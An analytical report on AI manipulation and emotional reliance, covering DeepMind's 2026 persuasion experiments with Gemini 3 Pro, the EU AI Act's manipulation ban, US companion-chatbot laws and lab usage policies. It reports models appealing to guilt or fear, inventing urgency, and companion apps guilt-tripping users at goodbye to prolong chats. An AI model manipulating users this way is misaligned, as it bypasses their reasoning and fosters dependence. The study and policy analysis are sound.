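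Researchers could measure covertness by asking users whether they noticed the influence, but the question itself may lead them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They say that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and does not accept it has been coerced. A letter that uses guilt to get someone's brother into rehab doesn't fit either description very well. The brother might see what the letter is doing, resent it and go anyway, even though he was free to throw it away. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely.

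Defining manipulation in terms of harm leads to political and moral disagreement, for instance over whether a recommender system that changes someone's politics has harmed them. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a tutoring program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's understanding.

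These markers are more useful for (B) than for (C). In (C), the model gains nothing if the brother goes to rehab, and the intention is the user's. Carroll and colleagues deliberately focus on systems that manipulate without any human intending it, so a policy based on their markers would still need another rule for users who want help influencing someone else.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The largest recent test is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and it distinguishes two harms. Process harm is the attempt to subvert the person's reasoning, so every case of manipulation involves it by definition. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for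 them.

The team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In the "explicit" version, the team told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit" version, the team gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

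Participants gave their opinion again and could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

To measure process harm, another language model looked for eight techniques in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
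- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of replies in the explicit version and 8.8% in the non-explicit version, where the model had only a goal.

If manipulative techniques were what changed people's minds, the explicit version should have been clearly more effective. Usually it wasn't.

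| Topic | Model compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more opinions and led more people to stake a bonus | Explicit strengthened existing opinions more often, with no difference in reversals or stakes |
| Health | Only the explicit version reversed more opinions, and the non-explicit version was less likely than the cards to strengthen them | Explicit reversed more opinions |

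Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model might also have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which could make guilt look less effective than it is.

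A more basic limitation is that the outcome measure counts everyone who changed their mind, including anyone who simply heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". They suggest, for example, that talking through an investment may have helped people engage with the technical details. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of whether an interface can expose manipulative tactics, defines manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective but likewise measures its effect by how far beliefs shift.

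The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, so a company that tests its chatbot only on Americans could easily misjudge its effects elsewhere.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues don't cover (B) or (C), because they did not test companionship and left out cases in which a person uses a model to influence someone else. The letter in (C) would still probably match their list of techniques, because it appeals to guilt. A rater who used only the list would have no reason to ask whether the brother deserved to feel guilty.

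### The EU's ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition of the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission says authorities should read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The ban applies only if all the conditions hold at once, with a plausible causal link between the system's technique and the harm.

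**The technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for anyone to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

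The ban also covers people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it, so it doesn't depend on the hidden-influence account. The lonely goodnight could therefore fall under the ban even if the user understands its purpose.

Despite the word "purposefully", no human needs to have intended the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It can also learn them from human feedback, if people give higher ratings to answers that use them. Incidental manipulation does not count, provided that the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A chatbot that accidentally makes things up may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if the company has warned users and added safeguards.

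The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so a minor influence isn't enough.

The European Commission judges this by the standard of the "average consumer", which it borrows from the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. This imaginary person is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. An authority decides how such a person would typically react. It can use behavioural research to do so, but it does not have to show that a certain percentage of customers were misled. In 2024, the Court of Justice added that cognitive biases may still impair an average consumer's decisions.

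Under the AI Act, authorities should normally consider the average member of the group the system affects. This would probably help the company in (B), since the average adult who uses a companion app knows it is software and can close it. But a character that remembers its users can learn what keeps each one talking. The Commission accepts that the average may be a poor guide when manipulation is personalised, and it allows authorities to consider specific individuals instead. That seems right for a companion app, where a recently widowed user and a bored student may have very different conversations with the same product.

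The impairment must lead people to a decision that they would not otherwise have made. In (B), that could be staying up for another hour or renewing a subscription. An authority needs enough evidence that the technique is likely, or able, to have this effect, which might come from scientific research or data about how people use the app. It does not have to prove that a particular user would have gone to bed. If users stay equally long when the character just says goodnight, the case should fail on this requirement.

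**Significant harm.** The resulting behaviour must cause significant harm to the person, another person or a group, or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act does not define "significant", so the Commission suggests looking at:

- how severe the harm is
- the context, including the person's existing condition and effects that build up over time
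- the scale and intensity of the harm, including how many people it affects
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible

The Commission admits that psychological harm is harder to measure. It may build up slowly and not be apparent at first, so authorities have to assess its severity case by case. A company can't tell from this how much anxiety or how many lost friendships would be severe enough.

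The Commission's examples show how much depends on this last condition. The ban could apply to a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Another app uses human-like features to be more appealing and keep users engaged, but it uses no other manipulative practices and is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. This second app remains legal, although a single transcript from it could look identical to one from the first.

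Whether harm was "reasonably likely" depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen it and what it did to prevent it. The company is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events the company could not have known about.

A single goodnight message expressing loneliness would therefore almost certainly be legal. Sending the same message every night to a user who is sleeping badly and has stopped seeing friends might not be, because short-lived effects can become significant when they occur often. Article 5(1)(b), which separately bans exploiting vulnerable people, covers vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness alone does not qualify, according to the Commission, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

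The letter in (C) is unlikely to break the ban, since its purpose is to get treatment for the brother. The Commission gives a comparable example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may suffer some stress, but the benefit to their health outweighs it, so the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm.

These conditions have not become much clearer in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still refers companies to the 2025 guidelines. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission assigned 38 more people in July to monitor AI companies, and named "harmful manipulation" among the risks its rules cover. But the first test of enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). No public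 decision seems to have applied the manipulation ban yet, so companies mostly have the Commission's examples to go by.

### Whether a ban should require harm

The best reason for a ban on manipulation to require harm is that a lot of manipulation is fairly innocent. Sarah Buss argues that romance often involves it, and Cohen thinks it helps people get through awkward social situations. Some even seems justified. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. A ban without a harm condition could cover all of these cases, at least when an AI system does the manipulating.

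Disagreement about what counts as manipulation strengthens the argument for a harm condition. If authorities had to decide (C) on the technique alone, the result could depend on which philosophical account they preferred. A harm condition limits the damage from a bad definition, because a company that causes no serious harm avoids the fine, which can reach 7% of turnover, whichever account the authority uses.

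Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Even if it is right to manipulate someone in order to help them, it would be better to help them some other way. A person may reasonably resent being handled like a device, whatever the result.

A rule that applies only when serious harm is likely also requires evidence that is hard to get before release. Developers can count guilt appeals in test conversations, but they can't ethically run an experiment that causes participants significant harm. Small harms spread across many users may fall outside the ban too, although the Commission's scale factor might help with this.

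The DeepMind results raise problems for both positions. Manipulative techniques did not reliably predict success, so counting them is a poor way to estimate harm, and someone who wants to ban them has to object to the techniques themselves. But this also means that a developer who measures only outcomes could approve a model that often tries to influence people by frightening them and usually fails.

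EU law can ban an AI system without requiring harm. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) has no "significant harm" condition, and the maximum fine is the same as for manipulation. But investigators can usually establish what an image shows and whether the person agreed to it, whereas they have no equally clear way to establish that a sentence bypassed someone's reason.

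This suggests that public bans on manipulation in general should require harm, with exceptions for specific acts that investigators can identify. A developer's own rules can be stricter, just as they can cover distress that no court would compensate. The character in (B) can say goodnight warmly without claiming that it will be lonely, and users who want a clingy character could still ask for one. Strictness is more harmful in (C), where a refusal could leave a frightened family without help. The model could reasonably help with a painful letter if it is true, but refuse to invent a stroke.

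## Emotional reliance on a chatbot

People can come to depend on a chatbot without anyone manipulating them. A man who talks to a patient, friendly chatbot every night for a year may stop phoning his friends, even if every message he receives is honest. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests did not cover emotional reliance. By the autumn of 2026, the company had defined a category for it, built tests and estimated how many users it affected, and twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Evidence about whether chatbots cause the problem has come more slowly.

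### How OpenAI defined it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists emotional reliance as one of three priorities, alongside suicide and self-harm, and conditions such as psychosis and mania. The company distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns of use, such as when a user seems attached only to the model "at the expense of" friends and family, their own well-being or their obligations.

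Under this definition, hours of use alone don't determine whether reliance is unhealthy. A widower who talks to ChatGPT for two hours every evening and sees his grandchildren at weekends probably has a healthy relationship with it. A student who talks to it for twenty minutes a day is probably relying on it unhealthily if she has dropped her friends because she feels only ChatGPT understands her. The test resembles the impairment criterion in psychiatric diagnosis and has a similar gap, because the company doesn't specify how many lost friends or missed lectures would make reliance unhealthy.

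More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported the work on all three priorities by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models and advising on the general approach. OpenAI wrote the detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and good and bad ways for a model to respond. Outside experts then reviewed its definitions.

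OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The company put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million at the time, so 0.15% would be roughly 1.2 million people. Heightened attachment is a broader category than attachment at the expense of the rest of someone's life, so the estimate could include people whose attachment doesn't have that effect. OpenAI also warns that the figures may change materially as its measurements improve, and false alarms matter a lot when a pattern is this rare.

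The company reported three improvements after it updated GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in recent real conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | About 80% fewer fell short of the guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies to difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | 97% complied, up from 50% |

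The clinicians' figure is the smallest, but this does not prove that the automated grader was too generous, because the clinicians compared the update with a different model. The 50% failure rate is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the test conversations were deliberately hard. All three measures assess what the model wrote, so they do not show whether any user became less attached to it.

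Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time across the three priorities, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How reliable their judgments were depends on how often they would have agreed by chance, which the kappa statistic corrects for. If two clinicians each reject half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejects only a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa drops to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that clinicians rejected.

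OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for future models. It has since reported scores in its system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. These scores can show when a new model handles such conversations worse than the last one. But they measure compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines, so if the guidelines are wrong about what makes people dependent, a model can score well and leave its users no better off.

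### Whether chatbots cause it

OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, which refers to attachment "at the expense of" relationships, implies that the chatbot is displacing those relationships. But people who are already lonely may be more likely to seek out chatbots.

Survey results could mislead people into thinking that companion apps cause loneliness. In a hypothetical town with 100 lonely residents and 100 who are not lonely, 40 of the lonely residents and 10 of the others use a companion app every day. The app has no effect on anybody. In a survey, 80% of daily users would still be lonely, compared with 40% of everyone else, and a newspaper could easily report that companion apps double the risk of loneliness.

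Randomised trials can avoid this problem, but only for the factors they randomise. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with 981 people, who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

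People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. This result received most of the attention, but participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so it has the same weakness as the survey in the invented town. The trial also assigned conversation topics, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to be less dependent. That result counts against a policy that treats every intimate conversation as a step towards dependence. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

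In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, and the benefit was about as large as that of talking to another person. In one study, the relief recurred over a week of daily conversations. A week is too short to show the effect on friendships, though, and a companion could relieve someone's loneliness each day but still leave them with fewer friends after two years.

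De Freitas's team also studied almost exactly the situation in conversation (B), where a companion character tells a user saying goodnight that it will be lonely. In a sample of 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps, roughly two in five replies used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the extra engagement came from curiosity and anger more than enjoyment. This is good evidence that the tactic prolongs conversations, but not that it creates lasting reliance, because a user who stays to argue out of anger might delete the app the next day.

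Surveys show that companion apps are common, especially among teenagers. According to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of teens had used an AI companion at least once, and more than half said they used one a few times a month. These figures measure use rather than emotional reliance, and the 72% includes teens who tried a companion only once.

A better trial would randomly offer some regular users a version of the app that doesn't claim to feel emotions, and track their friendships for a year. Until somebody runs one, it is reasonable to think that some designs increase reliance, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

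### Laws that list features

Legislators have acted without waiting for that evidence, mostly by regulating what a chatbot does. This approach means they do not have to define an unhealthy attachment.

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its category. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines the product partly by its capacity to meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition comes close to describing what people might rely on, but the law's duties barely address reliance. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and they must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, limit sexual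 content and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

An earlier draft of the law included a duty to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law contains no such clause. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that year, AB 1064, because he thought it would effectively ban the technology for children, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. He promised to work on a replacement.

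Other states followed, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the twelve laws in place on 1 September 2026. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures to prevent emotional dependency and manipulation, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Connecticut's law is broader and forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, even if none has occurred.

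These laws are more specific about suicide than about reliance. Oregon's law requires operators to draw on clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, and California's SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. SB 243 has no similar requirement to measure or report dependence.

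Newsom's replacement bill, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), combines an effect test with a list of forbidden conduct. An operator must assess the risk of several "covered harms" before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that it allows children to use. One is "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". Physical and financial harms need only be foreseeable, so the word "severe", which the law does not define, raises the bar only for psychological harm.

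The list is more concrete. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from, among other things:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
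- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context

The clause on emotional support mentions reliance explicitly, but it restricts only what the chatbot encourages. A thirteen-year-old could confide in the chatbot every night, and the operator would comply as long as the chatbot never encouraged it. Other provisions may help that child a little, since operators must by default turn off notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day.

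Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, and that deletion has no delayed start date, so it probably takes effect in January. For six months, California may therefore have fewer rules protecting children than before.

### New York's twelve features

New York already had a companion law that applied to users of all ages, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one for minors, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Seven of them concern the way a chatbot relates to the child. It may not:

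- suggest that it is human, alive or experiences human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
- engage in flattery or sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use personal or health information that the user gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before
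- deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature

Four more items cover sexual content, promoting suicide or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails. The remaining item lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

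The law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, except tools limited to purposes such as customer service or technical help. It therefore appears to cover ChatGPT, although ChatGPT is not marketed as a companion.

New York and California also use different standards for judging the effect on a child. California's standard is harm to a "reasonable child", while New York's test for deception explicitly includes "credulous and unthinking minors". New York's test suits a product that a lonely ten-year-old may use, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that most children would have understood.

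### The goodnight under each rule

Suppose the user in conversation (B) had instead stopped seeing friends in order to talk to the companion, and had told it so. The result would then depend on the user's age under the state laws, and on what is happening in the user's life under OpenAI's definition, if we apply that definition to a product other than ChatGPT.

| User and reply | OpenAI's category | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 |
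|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with an ordinary social life, "I'll be lonely" | Probably not reliance | Allowed after an age check | Allowed after an age check |
| Adult who has dropped their friends, "I'll be lonely" | Reliance, and a bad reply | Allowed after an age check | Allowed after an age check |
| Minor with an ordinary social life, "I'll be lonely" | Probably not reliance | Forbidden | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
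| Minor who has dropped their friends, "Sleep well" | Reliance, and probably a missed chance to encourage them to see people | Allowed | Allowed, within the time limits |

In New York, an operator may provide the listed features, such as a character saying it misses the user, only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has checked their age by an approved method. Adults may therefore have to prove their age, because simply claiming to be an adult is not enough. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, objected that this amounts to age verification for everybody and undermines the rule that operators are responsible only for minors they actually know about.

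The second row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes these laws will prevent emotional reliance. The laws don't protect an adult in obvious difficulty from a chatbot saying something that would be illegal if the user were seventeen. Age is a poor proxy for who is at risk, though there is a respectable reason for treating adults differently, since they are entitled to choose a clingy character and to neglect their friends.

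The lists can also cover replies that developers write to discourage reliance. OpenAI gives an example in which a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. In the recommended reply, the model says it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me", then encourages the user to value human company. If the user is a fifteen-year-old in New York, those words could count as a suggestion that the model has human emotions. OpenAI could easily delete them, but it would be harder to write a warm reply to an isolated teenager that nobody could mistake for a claim to have feelings.

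### Harmless warmth and new designs

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, has found several awkward cases under New York's law. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, describes two of them. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be offering encouragement or forbidden flattery. And if a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut chocolate bar the next, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier mention to warn them.

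The allergy case is a drafting mistake that New York could fix. California's default ban on memory exempts information necessary for the child's safety. The proud chatbot case is harder because the same sentence can be kind or manipulative depending on what came before it. California's law accounts for this by forbidding praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but leaves the rater to decide what is proportionate. New York's law does not define flattery at all. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the forum, says the broad wording raises questions about where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

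Companies may respond by removing useful products. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, told New York that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The Business Council argued that poorer students would lose most because they use these tools in place of private tutors. Both groups have an interest in weaker rules, but a general-purpose tutor would have trouble avoiding every opinion or remark about a student's frustration.

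Lists can also miss features that encourage reliance. Suppose a companion chatbot never claims to feel anything, but ends each evening by promising to reveal a secret tomorrow. Curiosity was one of the emotions that kept people talking in the goodbye experiments, yet this design does not clearly match any of New York's seven relational features. The attorney general's power to add features may not help, since a cliffhanger need not simulate companionship or deceive anyone. The list also does not address what is probably a chatbot's most attractive quality, that it is always available and never tires of the user.

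The reply to these objections is that investigators can check a transcript against a list, as with any conduct clause. A transcript won't show whether the user has been neglecting her sister unless she mentions it, and even then somebody has to judge whether the chatbot was the reason. A company can also test for claims of emotion before release, when there are no dependent users to count. The Attorney General's office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A prosecutor has good reason to prefer rules whose violation can be proved from a transcript.

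That argument is strong for simulated emotion, secrecy and requests to come back, but weak for flattery. It also depends on how much a company has to pay for a rare mistake. New York's definition applies if a feature produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. A chatbot that produced one forbidden output in every 100,000 replies to minors would produce 100 in ten million. If a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million, however hard the company had tried to prevent them. California's requirement of "reasonable measures" gives the company a defence, but leaves room for dispute about what was reasonable.

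A sensible compromise would apply strict liability to a short list of plain statements, such as a chatbot saying it is lonely, and the reasonable-measures standard to everything that depends on tone. Regulators would still need to measure reliance itself, because a company could comply fully with the list while its young users grew more dependent. One opportunity to do so is from January to July 2027, when New York's list will be in force and California's will not. Researchers could follow teenagers in both states during that period, unless companies give all of them the New York version.

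## What published lab policies define and what they leave open

State laws on companion chatbots mostly protect children, while AI developers' own rules also apply to adults. Those rules could in principle help an adult who has dropped their friends to talk to a companion app, but they mostly list forbidden acts and rarely define psychological harm, emotional harm or manipulation.

### The current documents

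Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts four earlier versions, the oldest from September 2023. The company published its constitution for the Claude models in January 2026.

OpenAI released its newest Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It had added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update on how models should relate to teenagers. Three other documents are shorter and more general: OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024, and Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models.

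| Document | Term | Test | How the developer explains it | What the reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Psychologically harmful conduct | Conduct | Nine listed items | Whether unlisted conduct counts |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Suicide and self-harm | Conduct | Examples, such as asking for methods | What counts as glamorising |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Emotional harm | Intent | No explanation | What emotional harm is, and whose intent matters |
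| Anthropic, usage policy | Manipulative techniques | Conduct, plus an unclear purpose or effect | No explanation | Which techniques are manipulative |
| Anthropic, constitution | Manipulation by Claude | Conduct | Describes fair and unfair ways to influence people | Whether an emotional appeal is accurate and relevant |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Self-harm, manipulation | Conduct | Short list, with no definition of manipulation | Which influence is manipulative |
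| OpenAI, Model Spec | Minimising harm | Firm limits, plus foreseeable effects | General explanation and examples | Which effects are foreseeable and bad enough |
| OpenAI, under-18 principles | Self-harm, body image, romantic roleplay | Subject of the conversation | List of higher-risk areas | How much extra care to take |
| Google, prohibited uses | Self-harm, harassment | Conduct | No explanation | Nearly everything |
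| Meta, Llama 4 policy | Self-harm | Conduct | Names suicide, cutting and eating disorders | What counts as promoting them |

The policies cover self-harm in the most detail, probably because it is the easiest of these harms to recognise in a transcript. They cover distress in the least detail, and the word does not appear in Anthropic's usage policy. Meta's Llama policy lists suicide and eating disorders among activities that risk death or bodily harm, but has no category for psychological harm. It therefore covers a request for starvation tips but barely addresses a case like that of the happy engineer whose theory of gravity is worthless.

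The short policies can also forbid more than the labs probably intend. Google's policy prohibits content that facilitates insulting other people, with possible exceptions for artistic and educational work. Read literally, it would forbid a birthday roast of a friend, which OpenAI's Model Spec generally allows.

Developers may have much more detailed definitions that they don't publish. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages with examples of acceptable and unacceptable chatbot replies. Some examples allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those examples after Reuters asked about them. A short public clause is therefore weak evidence about whether a company has an operational definition and whether that definition is good.

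### Anthropic's nine items

Anthropic uses the phrase "psychologically harmful" only once in its policy, in the heading "Do Not Engage in Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". The list below it covers:

- promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm
- promoting or facilitating eating disorders
- promoting harmful ideals of body weight or shape
- creating or sharing intimate images without consent
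- shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing individuals
- coordinating harassment
- promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence or cruelty to animals
- building or supporting deceptive products intended to cause emotional harm
- sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models

The policy could have included a definition, as it does for other terms. It defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law, and a "qualified person" as someone with the training or experience to evaluate an answer in the relevant field, plus a licence where the law requires one.

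The list is also open-ended, because Anthropic introduces it with "This includes". Suppose a man uses Claude to draft friendly messages that gradually convince his flatmate she is losing her memory. He isn't obviously shaming or harassing her. His lies probably break a separate rule against misleading information, but most people would say the main problem is the psychological harm, which only the heading covers.

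Looking for what the listed examples have in common, as lawyers often do to interpret a general phrase, doesn't help much here. Some of the items protect the user, some protect other people, and glorified gore may have no particular victim. Several involve cruelty, but a dieting influencer who promotes an unhealthy body shape may sincerely want to help. The list gives a rater clear cases of psychologically harmful conduct but no way to recognise unlisted ones.

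Most of the items test conduct, so a reviewer can apply them without knowing whether anybody was hurt. But this means the policy can treat a person in danger as an offender. Anthropic lists "soliciting methods" as an example of promoting or facilitating self-harm, and the policy applies to anyone who submits a message, so a suicidal user who asks for a method breaks the rules. Yet Anthropic wants Claude to answer such a person with care and compassion, and to suggest contacting a helpline, a mental health professional, or a trusted friend or relative. Anthropic says only that it "may" act on violations, so it can overlook this one, but a frightened user who reads the policy will not learn that.

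The policy is more precise about mental health advice. A business that uses Claude to assess, diagnose or treat a mental health condition must have a qualified person review each recommendation before it reaches the individual, and must disclose that it used AI. General education about stress or sleep is exempt. An app that told the sleepless user in (D) that they were psychotic would need a human reviewer. An app that only agreed about the television presenter probably would not need one, because agreeing with a delusion is not a diagnosis.

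### Cruelty towards the model

Anthropic's rule on how users treat its models is new. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company's explanation that the rule applies only in "extreme cases" where users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, describe Anthropic as uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status. They add that the company cares about Claude's psychological security both for Claude's own sake and because it may affect the model's judgement and safety. The cruelty clause is consistent with either reason. Because the clause tests the user's conduct, a reviewer can recognise that a user has spent three hours abusing the model for no purpose without first deciding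 whether the model can suffer.

Anthropic's policy defines the boundary on cruelty towards Claude more carefully than the boundaries that protect people, which is odd. It prohibits cruelty towards Claude only when it is both sustained and needless, but it prohibits users from "shaming" an individual with no exception for shaming that is brief or has a good purpose. The difference may reflect how often users swear at chatbots, since a rule without "sustained" and "needless" would cover many of these users. But adding "needless" to the rule about people would also be useful, particularly for the guilt letter in (C).

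The policy also omits the exemptions for frustration and testing. A novelist who wanted to know whether an abusive character could shout at Claude would have to find the announcement or a news report about it.

### Emotional harm and impaired decisions

Anthropic's policy contains two clauses about deceptive or manipulative products, in different sections. One forbids developing or supporting a product or service that uses or facilitates deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm".

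This clause covers very little. It would apply to an app that imitated a dead husband's voice to torment his widow. But people who build manipulative products usually want money or attention, and any misery they cause is a side effect. If the developer in (B) keeps the lonely goodnight message because it sells subscriptions, the clause does not apply, however bad users feel.

The clause is also ambiguous about whose intent matters. Suppose a company sells an app that fakes text messages from other people's numbers. The company only wants subscribers, but some of them use the app to terrify former partners. The app facilitates deception meant to cause emotional harm, so it breaks the rule if the users' intent counts, but it is allowed if the company itself has to intend the harm. Anthropic could settle this by adding "by you or your customers".

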